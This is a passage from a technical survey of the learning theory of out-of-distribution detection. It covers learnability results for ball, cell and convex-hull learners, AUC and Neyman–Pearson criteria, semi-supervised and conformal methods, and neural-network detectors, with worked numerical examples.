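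With C = γ = 1 again, a cell of length t that contains a possible OOD input has an ID probability of at most t². The learner accepts a cell if it contains at least a 2t² share of the training examples. If the sample is large enough for these shares to be accurate, the learner rejects every cell that contains a possible OOD input and accepts every cell with an ID probability of at least 4t². The interval of length 4 contains 4/t cells, so the cells below 4t² have a total ID probability of at most 16t. To keep this total within 0.05, the learner needs 1,280 cells and, by Garov and Chaudhuri's bound, about 3.1 million examples.

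That is more than fifty times as many as in the OOD case, because the learner now has to estimate how common each cell is, and one example is no longer enough to make a cell safe. The learner also flags rare ID inputs, such as the hairless cat, even if its training data contains a few of them.

Both versions are uniformly learnable if the ID support is bounded and only non-uniformly learnable if it isn't. For the ID version with unbounded support, Garov and Chaudhuri use the learner that first measures the ID data. They do this because an unlucky sample could lead the density learner to accept a dangerous cell, and a test on ID examples wouldn't reveal the mistake.

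Normal distributions satisfy the Hölder condition, but their support is the whole space, so no other distribution can have a support disjoint from it. The results in this section therefore don't apply when either the ID or the OOD inputs are normally distributed. They do apply to densities that fall gradually to zero and stay there, such as a triangular density.

### Nearest-neighbour detectors

The ball learner is very similar to a detector that people use in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) pass each input through a trained network, take the features from its second-to-last layer and scale them to length 1. They then measure the distance to the k-th nearest training example (k is now a number of neighbours) and accept the input if this distance is below a threshold.

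With k = 1 and the threshold set to τ, this is the ball learner applied to features. With a larger k, the detector accepts a point only if at least k balls cover it, which makes it more like the density learner. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues state that nearest-neighbour detection is consistent when the supports are more than τ apart, the input space is compact and an ordinary classifier can learn the ID classes. For the detector alone, with one neighbour and threshold τ, consistency follows directly from the covering bound. Finitely many cells cover a compact space, so the bound k/(e·n), where k is the number of cells, falls to zero as n grows.

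Consistency depends on how we set the threshold and the number of neighbours, k. Sun and colleagues choose the threshold so the detector accepts a high share of ID data, such as 95%, and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also starts from a chosen ID error rate. If that rate stays at 5%, the ID risk never approaches zero, even when a perfect detector exists. As the sample grows, k must also become a vanishing share of it. When Sun and colleagues used only 1% of the ImageNet training images, they reduced k from 1,000 to 10, which kept it at about 0.1% of the sample. If k stays at that share and the threshold is τ, the detector will always flag an isolated group of ID inputs that makes up less than 0.1% of the data.

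The theorem also requires a gap between the features of ID and OOD inputs, and this gap depends on the network. Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to place images of the same class close together. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the detector accepted 11% of OOD images on average over five datasets, but 39% of CIFAR-100 images. On ImageNet, scaling the features to length 1 reduced the share of accepted OOD images by 61%.

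Sun and colleagues describe their method as free of distributional assumptions, meaning assumptions about the shape of the ID features. However, their theoretical justification assumes that OOD data is equally likely to appear anywhere outside the region where ID density is high. Under this assumption, they show that the detector matches the best rule for the estimated densities. The result gives no guarantee if OOD inputs are concentrated near the ID data.

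### Choosing a radius without knowing the gap

Statisticians have long used unions of balls to estimate the support of a distribution. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) traces the method to a 1980 paper by Devroye and Wise. Recovering the exact support requires the radius to shrink as the sample grows. If τ is known, an OOD detector can keep the radius fixed, because it doesn't matter if the detector accepts points in the gap where no inputs occur.

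Without a known τ, the detector has to use a shrinking radius too. Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, give a recommended minimum for d dimensions:

radius > [2·log(n)/(n·s·ω)]^(1/d).

Here ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and s is a constant such that every small ball centred in the support has probability at least s times its volume. For a uniform distribution on [0, 1], s is 1/2, because half of a ball centred at an end point lies outside the interval. With 1,000 examples, the minimum radius is then about 0.014. For a uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube, it is about 1.19, which is longer than the cube's sides. Balls that large would cover many OOD inputs well outside the cube.

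More data reduces the radius only slowly. Under suitable conditions on the shape of the support, the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many examples.

### Convex hulls

If the ID support is convex and disjoint from the OOD support, a learner that accepts exactly the convex hull of its training examples has zero OOD risk, even without a gap between the supports or a smooth density.

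There is a simple way to find its average ID risk. Draw n + 1 ID examples and treat one of them, chosen at random, as the test input. If no two examples are identical, the test input lies outside the hull of the other n exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1. So

average ID risk = (average number of corners among n + 1 examples)/(n + 1).

In one dimension, the corners are the smallest and largest examples, so the average ID risk is 2/(n + 1). This risk falls to 0.05 after 39 examples for any ID distribution, however long its support, so this case is uniformly learnable.

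In two dimensions, the number of corners depends on the ID distribution. If ID inputs are uniform on a disc, about 34 of 1,001 examples are corners, which gives an average ID risk of roughly 3%. But if ID inputs all lie on a circle, every example is a corner and the risk is 100%.

The circle isn't convex, but Garov and Chaudhuri make the support convex by spreading a small share of the ID probability over the inside. If that share is 1%, the hull never contains more than 1% of the ID probability, so the ID risk is at least 99% for every sample size.

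No other learner can solve this problem either. The proof uses the disc as the base domain, with most of the ID probability on the edge. A straight line cuts off a thin slice, and the OOD input is a point on the removed arc. If the slice is thin enough, it plays the same role as a short gap on the line, so the earlier argument rules out even non-uniform learning here too. Garov and Chaudhuri move the slice's probability to a point outside the disc, which would make the ID support non-convex. Moving it to the centre of the disc instead repairs the proof.

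Non-uniform learning becomes possible if the ID distribution has a density. The edge of a convex set has area zero, so almost every ID input then lies inside the edge. The proof that the hull eventually contains nearly all ID inputs uses Tukey depth. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest ID probability of any half-plane that contains it.

1. A point lies in the hull if every half-plane that contains it also contains a training example.
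2. Half-planes have finite VC dimension, so for any λ > 0, a large enough sample is very likely to hit every half-plane with an ID probability of at least λ. The hull then contains every point whose depth is at least λ.
3. Every point inside the edge has positive depth. As λ approaches zero, the points of depth at least λ therefore come to include all the ID probability, and the ID risk approaches zero.

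The required sample size depends on how much of the ID probability lies at low depth. For example, most of it could lie in a thin ring just inside the edge of the disc. The distribution would still have a density, but the number of examples the learner needs grows without limit as the ring gets thinner.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner is uniform here by placing a tiny disc at each corner of a regular polygon. Any selection of these discs can hold nearly all the ID probability while the others hold the OOD inputs, because the convex hull of the selected discs doesn't intersect the others. The polygon can have any number of corners, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies. It can also be arbitrarily small, so the proof still works when the ID support is bounded.

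### The results together

The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for inputs that are real vectors and learners that may return any subset of the inputs. "Yes" means that every domain space satisfying the assumptions is learnable. "No" means that the space of all domains satisfying them isn't learnable, although a smaller space might be.

| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable | What the learner accepts |
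|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No | – |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Only if the ID support is bounded | Balls of radius τ around the examples |
| Disjoint supports, Hölder-continuous OOD density | Yes | Only if the ID support is bounded | Small cells that contain an example |
| Disjoint supports, Hölder-continuous ID density | Yes | Only if the ID support is bounded | Small cells that contain many examples |
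| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | Only in one dimension | Only in one dimension | The convex hull of the examples |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID distribution with a density | Yes | Only in one dimension, even if the ID support is bounded | The convex hull of the examples |

### Could the training data show that an assumption is false?

Training data can't refute an assumption about where the OOD inputs lie. Suppose we assume that OOD inputs are at least τ away from the ID support, but the true ones are closer. If the ID support is bounded, a different domain can have the same ID distribution and OOD inputs far enough away to satisfy the assumption, and it would produce the same training samples. The same reasoning applies to disjoint supports and to the Hölder condition on the OOD density. When one of these assumptions is false, the learner can accept many OOD inputs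 without any sign of a problem.

A bound on the ID support is easy to refute, because it takes only two training examples at least R apart. If the bound is false but no such pair has appeared, the ball learner still has zero OOD risk. It may flag too many ID inputs, but a test on fresh ID examples would show this.

Data can also refute the Hölder condition on the ID density when C and γ are fixed. On a line with C = γ = 1, the density can't exceed 1, because it would fall so slowly on both sides of a higher peak that the total probability would be more than 1. An interval of length 0.1 can therefore contain at most 10% of the ID probability. If half of 1,000 examples fall in an interval that short, the assumption is almost certainly false. Enough data would reveal any other violation too, but no fixed sample size is large enough to detect every violation. For example, the density might satisfy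 the condition except for a gap one millionth long, and the OOD inputs might all lie in that gap.

It is harder to tell whether the ID distribution has a density. A distribution with a density has zero probability of producing the same value twice, so two identical examples would be strong evidence against one, except that computers round numbers, which can also cause repeats. The absence of repeats doesn't settle the question either. If the ID inputs were spread evenly over a trillion points chosen at random from [0, 1], a sample of 1,000 would almost never contain a repeat and would look just like a sample from the uniform distribution. Cholaquidis and colleagues prove that no method can settle on the right answer for every distribution, even with unlimited data. The convex hull learner is safe either way. If the ID inputs lie mostly on a circle, it still accepts no OOD inputs, and its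 failure can be detected from its high ID risk on fresh examples.

A false assumption of convexity is more dangerous. If ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3], the hull learner soon accepts nearly all of [0, 3]. Its ID risk is close to zero, but it also accepts any OOD inputs between 1.2 and 1.8. The lack of samples between 1 and 2 looks suspicious but doesn't refute convexity, because the ID distribution might put one input in a billion there.

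Such a stretch can be conclusive under a further assumption about the density. *A Generalization of the maximal-spacings in several dimensions and a convexity test* (2014) assumes that the examples are uniform on the support and measures the largest empty ball inside their hull. As the sample grows, this ball shrinks to nothing if and only if the support is convex. Chen, Freilich and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-based high-dimensional convexity testing*, study convexity testing with points drawn from a known normal distribution, each labelled by whether it lies in the set. Even then, a test that never rejects a convex set needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. An OOD learner doesn't have these labels.

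## Other criteria and other information for the learner

So far, the learner has seen only ID examples and has had to bring the α-risk, the weighted sum of ID risk and OOD risk, close to its lowest value. A user may care more about how well a score ranks inputs, or about the OOD risk at a fixed rate of false alarms, neither of which depends on α. The learner may also have data other than ID examples, such as unlabelled test inputs or a few outliers.

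### Ranking inputs without a threshold

The AUC measures how well a score ranks inputs before anyone has chosen a threshold. For a score r that should be higher for ID inputs,

AUC = P(r(x) > r(x′)) + ½ · P(r(x) = r(x′)),

where x is a random ID input and x′ an independent random OOD input. A score that ranks every ID input above every OOD input has an AUC of 1, and a constant score has an AUC of 0.5. The formula always compares one ID input with one OOD input, however common each kind is at test time, so α doesn't appear in it.

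Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable under AUC if, for every domain in the space, the average AUC of the learner's score comes within ε(n) of the highest AUC in its class. This criterion removes the conflict that an unknown α caused in the example of overlapping intervals, where ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and OOD inputs are uniform on [0.8, 1.8]. No threshold suits every α, but −x is always a best score. It can misrank an ID input and an OOD input only if both fall in the overlap, which happens for 4% of pairs, and it misranks half of those. Its AUC is therefore 0.98, the highest possible, and a learner that always returns −x succeeds in this domain.

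The learner still needs to know where the OOD inputs lie. Fang and colleagues show that a linear condition is necessary for AUC too. Because α plays no part, the natural version mixes two OOD distributions, D and D′, that can accompany the same ID distribution. If the domain space also contains their mixtures, then for every weight w between 0 and 1,

highest AUC against w·D + (1 − w)·D′ = w × (highest AUC against D) + (1 − w) × (highest AUC against D′).

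As with the α-risk, this holds because the training samples don't depend on w, so the learner's average AUC is a straight line in w.

For example, suppose the ID input is the toss of a fair coin, and the OOD coin always lands heads or always lands tails. Against the heads-only coin, the best score ranks tails above heads and has an AUC of 0.75, because the fair coin lands tails half the time and the scores tie otherwise. The opposite score has an AUC of 0.75 against the tails-only coin. But an equal mixture of the two OOD coins behaves like a fair coin, so every score has an AUC of 0.5 against it, and the condition fails. Any score's AUCs against the two one-sided coins add up to 1, so every learner falls at least 0.25 short of the best AUC in one of the two domains.

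Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility theorems for AUC in the total space and, under some conditions, in the separate space. Their positive results are weaker for AUC than for risk. For finite-ID-distribution spaces, they prove that the compatibility condition is necessary and sufficient for learnability under risk, but they give no necessary and sufficient condition under AUC.

A guarantee on the AUC is also less useful because a detector needs a threshold. Suppose one score ranks 5% of OOD inputs above all ID inputs and the rest below them, while another ranks 5% of ID inputs below all OOD inputs and the rest above them. Both scores have an AUC of 0.95, but at a threshold where the ID risk is 4%, a detector using the first score accepts 5% of OOD inputs and a detector using the second accepts all of them.

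A very high AUC does limit the OOD risk. If scores have no ties, 1 − AUC is the average OOD risk over thresholds whose ID risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Since the OOD risk can only fall as the ID risk rises,

OOD risk at an ID risk of p ≤ (1 − AUC)/p.

A detector with an AUC of 0.99 that flags 5% of ID inputs accepts at most 20% of OOD inputs. With an AUC of 0.95, it could accept all of them.

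### A limit on false alarms

Users often know how many false alarms they can tolerate even if they don't know α. Under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, we set a limit on the ID risk and look for the detector with the lowest OOD risk within that limit. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) describes OOD detection this way, as a hypothesis test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from D_in, and the alternative is that it doesn't. The ID risk is the test's false alarm rate, and 1 minus the OOD risk is the test's power, the probability of catching an OOD input.

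Let the ID inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The likelihood ratio f_out/f_in is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags every input above some threshold. A threshold of 1.645 gives an ID risk of 0.05 and an OOD risk of 0.36. The score −x has an AUC of 0.92.

If the OOD inputs follow N(−2, 1) instead, the same detector accepts almost all of them. Flagging inputs far from 0 in either direction is safer.

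| Detector | ID risk | OOD risk against N(2, 1) | OOD risk against N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag x above 1.645 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.9999 |
| Flag x above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two-sided detector is safer but has a higher OOD risk against N(2, 1). The AUC of its score, −|x|, is 0.86 against either N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1). No detector with an ID risk of 5% can have an OOD risk below 0.48 against both. To see this, suppose the OOD inputs come equally often from the two distributions. The likelihood ratio then rises with the distance from 0, so the two-sided detector is the best against this mixture. Any detector that did better against both would also do better against the mixture, which is impossible.

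Once we have a score, we can set the threshold using ID data alone, but to choose between the scores −x and −|x|, we need to know which OOD distributions are possible. So if we limit false alarms, we no longer need to know α, but we still need a domain space.

### A reference measure instead of the OOD distribution

One option is to assume an OOD distribution. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) starts from a known probability distribution µ, the reference measure, and a level ρ > 0. It treats an input x as anomalous when h(x) ≤ ρ, where h is the density of D_in relative to µ. The region where h is above ρ is a density level set, and an ideal detector accepts exactly that region.

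They prove that finding this region is a two-way classification task. The risk to minimise is

1/(1 + ρ) × ID risk + ρ/(1 + ρ) × µ(accepted region),

which is the α-risk with µ as the OOD distribution and α = ρ/(1 + ρ). Both terms are measurable. Held-out ID examples give an estimate of the first, and points drawn from µ give an estimate of the second. Researchers had previously judged such detectors by the size, under µ, of the region where the detector disagrees with the true level set. Steinwart and colleagues strongly believe that no method can estimate this size from data with guaranteed accuracy. The classification risk can replace it, because the risk approaches its lowest possible value exactly when the size of the disagreement approaches zero, provided that inputs with density exactly ρ have measure zero.

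This result supports the common trick of generating artificial outliers and training an ordinary classifier to separate them from the ID examples. Steinwart and colleagues do this with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries by comparing inputs through a similarity function. They show that its risk approaches the lowest possible for every ID distribution that has a density relative to µ, if the input space is compact and the similarity function is flexible enough. They warn that the justification covers only outliers drawn from µ and weighted to match ρ. Other ways of generating outliers may work badly.

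In one experiment, they represented 16 months of one computer's network traffic as 11,664 hourly records with 12 features each, and took the reference measure µ to be uniform. At nearly all values of ρ, their method had a much lower estimated risk than the standard one-class support vector machine. They add that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class method, which doesn't use µ.

Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, fix the ID risk instead of ρ. The minimum volume set for an ID risk of 5% is the smallest region under µ that contains at least 95% of the ID probability. It is also the region that the best Neyman–Pearson detector accepts when the OOD inputs come from µ. Fang and colleagues' learner for density-based spaces used the same idea with a target of 100%, choosing the smallest region that contained every training example.

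Minimum volume sets have a practical advantage when we don't know how wide a range µ should cover. For ID inputs from N(0, 1) and µ uniform on [−5, 5], the minimum volume set for an ID risk of 5% is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. (The ID inputs outside [−5, 5], about one in two million, are negligible.) This is also the level set for ρ = 0.584. If we widen µ to [−50, 50], the minimum volume set stays the same, but the level set for ρ = 0.584 grows to run from −2.91 to 2.91, and its ID risk falls to 0.4%.

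Scott and Nowak's learner chooses the smallest region in its class that contains at least a share 0.95 − φ of the n training examples. If the class has VC dimension V, the tolerance is

φ = √(32 · (V·log n + log(8/δ))/n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the region then contains at least 0.95 − 2φ of the ID probability, and it is no larger than the smallest region in the class that contains 0.95. The constants are conservative, so the guarantee can be weak even with many examples. For intervals, with V = 2, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, φ is about 0.032, which guarantees only that the ID risk is at most about 11.5%. A user who must keep the ID risk at or below 5% can instead require a share of 0.95 + φ, which gives a larger region.

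The guarantee holds for every ID distribution, as in supervised learning, and a finite VC dimension is enough. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because there is now only one OOD distribution and the learner knows it. The OOD guarantee is stated for µ. In the example, the accepted interval has measure 0.39 under µ, so the detector accepts 39% of OOD inputs if they are uniform on [−5, 5]. But it accepts 48% if they follow N(2, 1), and all of them if they are uniform on [−0.5, 0.5].

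We can extend the guarantee to other OOD distributions by bounding their density relative to µ. If it is at most c everywhere, then

OOD risk ≤ c × µ(accepted region).

If the accepted region has size 0.39, the bound on the OOD risk is 0.78 for c = 2, and for c = 3 it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. If the region has size 0.0001, which is plausible when inputs have many features, the OOD risk is at most 1% even for c = 100. The limit we assume on c defines the domain space, and we have to justify it without seeing any OOD inputs.

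### What a single score cannot detect

Zhang and colleagues proved that a detector based on one score misses some OOD distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends their theorem to pairs of OOD distributions. For any score that different inputs often share, there are two OOD distributions, different from each other and from D_in, under which the score has the same distribution as under D_in. Like theirs, the proof shifts probability among inputs with the same score, but it does so in two different ways.

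For example, suppose we use the two-sided detector and the OOD inputs are the absolute values of draws from N(0, 1). Their distances from 0 have the same distribution as those of ID inputs, so the detector flags 5% of them and the AUC is 0.5. The result is the same if we make every draw negative instead.

The theorem doesn't apply to a score that gives every input a different value, such as x itself on the line. But a detector has to turn its score into a decision, and any detector that accepts some ID inputs will accept every input from some OOD distribution. One such distribution is D_in restricted to the region the detector accepts. For the detector that flags x above 1.645, this is the normal distribution restricted to x ≤ 1.645.

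*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes computing many statistics for each input, mainly to tell different kinds of OOD input apart. The statistics come from a generative model that gradually removes noise from images. In its experiments with CIFAR-10, standard scores separated ID images from OOD images well, but quite different kinds of OOD images got similar scores. More statistics can help distinguish these kinds, but they don't remove the blind spot, because any rule that combines them to accept or flag inputs still accepts some fixed region.

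In the example with only positive numbers, more inputs would help. The probability that ten ID inputs in a row are all positive is 1 in 1,024, so a run of ten positive numbers is strong evidence that something has changed, even though each number looks normal on its own.

### More information for the learner

In the setups below, the learner has information besides its ID examples. Each setup needs an assumption that limits the possible distributions, as the domain space does, and the guarantees don't all bound the same quantity.

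| What the learner has besides ID examples | What the guarantee bounds | Assumption in place of the domain space |
|---|---|---|
| A reference measure µ | The ID risk, and the OOD risk against µ | OOD inputs come from µ |
| An unlabelled sample that includes OOD inputs | The ID risk, and how far the OOD risk is above the lowest in the class | The sample and future inputs have the same ID and OOD distributions |
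| An unlabelled sample and an upper bound on α | The OOD risk | As above, and the bound on α is correct |
| Labelled example outliers | Both risks | Future OOD inputs come from the same distribution as the examples |
| The test inputs | The share of flagged inputs that are ID | ID scores have the same joint distribution in any order |
| The test inputs, and class labels for the ID examples | Wrong predictions on the test inputs, and refusals on ID inputs | One function in a class of finite VC dimension labels every input correctly |

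### An unlabelled sample that includes OOD inputs

A deployed system collects unlabelled inputs, some of which may be OOD. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) give the learner m ID examples and n unlabelled inputs drawn from the mixture (1 − α)·D_in + α·D_out. The learner doesn't know α, and D_out can be any distribution.

Their method treats the unlabelled sample as if all of it were OOD and trains a classifier to separate it from the ID sample. This works because, if f_mix is the density of the mixture,

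f_mix(x)/f_in(x) = (1 − α) + α · f_out(x)/f_in(x).

When α is positive, the left-hand side increases with the likelihood ratio on the right, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. For any limit on the ID risk, the detector that is best against the mixture is therefore also best against the true OOD distribution.

Suppose the ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and the learner doesn't know whether the OOD inputs lie above or below them. In a sample of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, 10% are OOD and follow N(−2, 1). About 450 inputs lie above 1.645 and about 1,089 lie below −1.645. Flagging either group gives an ID risk of 5%, so flagging the lower group must catch more OOD inputs, and the learner can choose this rule without knowing α.

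In the earlier example with dice, half the rolls in a large batch were sixes, and the learner couldn't tell whether α was 0.4 or 1. Under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, the learner doesn't need to know α. Sixes are three times as common in the batch as under the fair die, and every other face is less common. For every α consistent with the batch, the best detector with ID risk at most 1/6 flags sixes.

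For a class of detectors with VC dimension V, the learner flags as many unlabelled inputs as it can while flagging little more than the permitted share of ID examples, say 5%. Blanchard and colleagues assume that some best detector in the class uses up this limit exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ID risk ≤ 0.05 + c·ε_m, and

OOD risk ≤ lowest OOD risk + (c/α)·(ε_m + ε_n),

where ε_k = √((V·log k + log(1/δ))/k), c is a constant, and the lowest OOD risk is over detectors in the class that meet the limit. The paper prints ε_n in the first bound, but this must be a slip, because only the m ID examples carry information about the ID risk alone.

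The bound contains the factor 1/α because rare OOD inputs hardly change the mixture. If α is 1% instead of 10% in the normal example, the two rules flag about 495 and 559 inputs, a difference that is much harder to distinguish from chance. When α is ten times smaller, the bound requires roughly a hundred times as many examples of both kinds for the same precision. If α is zero, the unlabelled sample gives no guidance, and Blanchard and colleagues offer a hybrid method that falls back on density level sets.

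They argue that unlabelled data matters much more for OOD detection than for ordinary classification, where it usually improves the error bounds only slightly. With an unlabelled sample, the learner can adapt to the actual OOD distribution, whereas a density level set relies on the OOD inputs being spread uniformly over the ID support.

A learner that nearly reaches the lowest OOD risk may still miss many OOD inputs, as the 0.36 in the normal example shows. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) uses the same two samples to guarantee a chosen detection rate, such as catching 95% of OOD inputs, while trying to keep false alarms low. We can find the OOD risk of a given detector from three numbers:

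OOD risk = (share of ID inputs accepted) − (share of ID inputs accepted − share of mixture accepted)/α.

The rule that flags everything below −1.645 accepts 95% of the ID inputs and 89.1% of the mixture. With α = 0.1, the formula gives an OOD risk of 0.95 − 0.059/0.1 = 0.36. If we don't know α, an upper bound on it still gives an upper bound on the OOD risk, as long as the detector accepts a smaller share of the mixture than of the ID inputs. For example, if α is at most 0.2, the OOD risk is at most 0.95 − 0.059/0.2, or about 0.66. We can then make the detector stricter until the bound meets the target, allowing for sampling error. The guarantee also covers later test inputs with a different α, provided that the OOD inputs still come from the same distribution.

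All of this requires the ID inputs to have the same distribution in both samples. Suppose a hospital's new scans include a new disease but also more elderly patients than the training set did. Both changes make the new scans differ from the old ones, so the learner may flag elderly patients. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, allow such a change if the new ID inputs stay within the support of the training distribution and some detector in the class separates them perfectly from the OOD inputs. With enough data, the learner can then flag as many new inputs as possible while flagging almost none of the training examples. This keeps it from flagging patients just for being elderly, since the training set included some elderly patients.

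Chaudhari and colleagues prove that weaker assumptions are not enough. Every algorithm has an average error of at least 50% for some distributions, even if the class contains a perfect detector and a further condition holds, one that suffices when only the proportions of the known classes change.

### Example outliers

If someone has labelled a few OOD inputs, we can estimate the OOD risk the same way as the ID risk. *PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) sets two thresholds on any existing score. One is set using ID examples and limits how often the detector flags ID inputs. The other is set using outliers that weren't used to train the score, and limits how often the detector accepts OOD inputs. Each limit holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the examples. If the two thresholds conflict, the detector abstains on inputs whose scores lie between them.

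In the example with ID inputs from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1), no single threshold keeps both risks at or below 5%, but a detector that can abstain can meet both limits. With unlimited examples, it would flag everything above 1.645, accept everything below 0.355, and abstain in between, where 31% of the ID inputs and 31% of the OOD inputs fall.

The method needs only 59 outliers to guarantee an OOD risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, if we set the threshold so that the detector accepts none of them. If the true OOD risk were above 5%, the detector would reject 59 outliers in a row with probability at most 0.95^59, which is just under 5%.

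The training sample can also contain outliers. In *Radon-Nikodým Derivative*, Mehendale, Challa and colleagues (2025) consider a labelled sample with a known proportion α of OOD inputs. They want a low risk when ID and OOD inputs are equally common, so they give more weight to the rarer kind. If the class contains a perfect detector and has finite VC dimension, ordinary supervised learning brings the α-risk close to zero. For α up to 1/2, the risk at equal proportions is at most 1/(2α) times the α-risk (50 times at α = 0.01), so it also approaches zero.

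With labelled examples from both distributions, the task is ordinary supervised learning and, as in any supervised problem, its guarantees may not hold when the test distribution changes. The detector with thresholds at 0.355 and 1.645 has a correct guarantee against N(2, 1) but accepts 99% of inputs from N(−2, 1). An image detector calibrated on house numbers may have a much higher OOD risk on textures.

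Developers often train the classifier on outliers they don't expect to meet later, such as images from an unrelated dataset. These outliers are in effect a sample from a reference measure µ, and Steinwart and colleagues note that their method also works when we can only draw samples from µ. The classifier learns to separate ID inputs from these outliers, so how well it detects other OOD inputs depends on how similar they are to the outliers used in training.

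### Known test inputs

A learner that has the whole batch of test inputs before it must decide can compare them with one another and with the ID examples. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2024), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, give each test input a p-value. If low scores are suspicious, it is

p = (1 + number of reference examples that score no higher)/(n + 1),

where the n reference examples are ID inputs set aside for this purpose. An ID input has a p-value of 0.05 or less with probability at most 5%, whatever the score and the ID distribution. The only assumption is that the scores of the reference examples and the ID test inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. The score may even use the test inputs, as long as it treats them and the reference examples alike.

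Most flagged inputs can be false alarms even when the ID risk is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test inputs are OOD, and the detector flags all of them along with 5% of the ID inputs. Of the 595 flagged inputs, 495, or 83%, are ID. Gazin and colleagues therefore bound the share of flagged inputs that are ID. Their bound holds with a chosen probability for every threshold at once, so a user can look at the results before choosing a threshold. The bound does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses, and it holds even for a score that ignores the input.

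*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) aims to prevent wrong predictions rather than identify where inputs come from. The learner has labelled training examples from D_in and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which may come from any distribution or be chosen by an adversary. For each test input, it either predicts a label or abstains. If some function in a class of finite VC dimension correctly labels every training and test input, the learner is guaranteed to make few wrong predictions on the test inputs and rarely abstain on ID inputs.

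For example, suppose the class contains the functions that output 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere. The training inputs are spread over [0, 1], with label 1 above 0.3 and label 0 otherwise. A test input at 5 could have either label, because the interval may end anywhere beyond the largest training example, so the learner should abstain. A test input at −4 must have label 0, because an interval containing both −4 and the training inputs with label 1 would also contain training inputs with label 0. The learner can therefore safely predict the label at −4 but not at 5, although both inputs are equally far from the training data. Under the theory in the earlier sections, accepting the input at −4 would be an error.

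A simplified procedure shows how the test inputs help.

1. Choose a classifier from the class that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another one that also fits them but disagrees with the first on more than 1% of the test inputs. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree.
3. Repeat this with the test inputs that remain, still counting 1% of the whole batch, until no such classifier exists.

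There are fewer than 100 repetitions, because each removes more than 1% of the test inputs. Both classifiers fit the training labels, so with a large enough training sample they disagree on very few ID inputs. If each disagreement covers at most 0.01% of the ID probability, the learner abstains on less than 1% of ID inputs. The correct labelling function also fits the training labels, so when the repetitions end, it disagrees with the chosen classifier on at most 1% of the test inputs. This limits the number of wrong predictions.

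Without the test inputs, the learner would have to prepare for every possible batch. In the earlier example with 1,000 points on a circle, a straight line may separate any single unseen point from the rest. After 100 training examples, the learner would have to abstain on about 90% of ID inputs to be sure of never mislabelling an unseen point. If it has the test inputs and an adversary has placed them all on the same unseen point, it only has to abstain there.

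According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up to this work, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that unlabelled test inputs are necessary for such guarantees, and their bounds depend on the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. A learner that abstains on 1% of ID inputs may abstain on a fraction of test inputs as large as 0.01 plus this distance, so at a distance of 0.3 it could abstain on 31% of them.

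The assumption about labels suits some kinds of OOD input better than others. If a cat-and-dog classifier predicts "cat" for a cartoon of a cat, the prediction is correct. But neither label is correct for an aeroplane. One could still assign it a label in the theory, but a guarantee that the learner usually predicts that label would be useless to someone who wants the system to flag the aeroplane as OOD.

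## What the theory says about neural-network detectors

Most detectors used in practice are neural networks, which can represent only some of the possible ways to accept or flag inputs. Fang and colleagues apply their theorems to two classes of fully connected networks.

A fully connected network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. In the hidden layers, the ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. The architecture is the list of layer widths, and the learner chooses the weights and constants.

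A network in the first class flags an input when the last of its K + 1 outputs is the largest. A detector in the second class compares a score, such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the energy score, with a fixed threshold.

The architecture limits what a detector can do. Suppose the input is a single number and the network has one hidden layer of ten units and two outputs, one for ID and one for OOD. Whatever the weights, the difference between the outputs is a line with at most ten corners. It crosses zero at most eleven times, so the detector can switch between accepting and flagging inputs at most eleven times.

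### Every digital image belongs to a finite set

Fang and colleagues prove that, in the separate space, some architecture makes OOD detection learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The theorem covers both classes of networks, provided that the loss for assigning an ID input to the wrong ID class never exceeds the loss for flagging it as OOD.

Both directions follow from earlier results. A network of fixed size has finite VC dimension, so the impossibility theorem for classes of finite VC dimension applies when there are infinitely many inputs. If the number of inputs is finite, a large enough network can label them in every possible way, so some choice of weights accepts exactly the ID support.

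Real data always meet the finiteness condition because computers store numbers with limited precision. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and with 8 bits per channel each has 256 possible values. The number of possible images is therefore

256^3072 = 2^24576 ≈ 10^7398.

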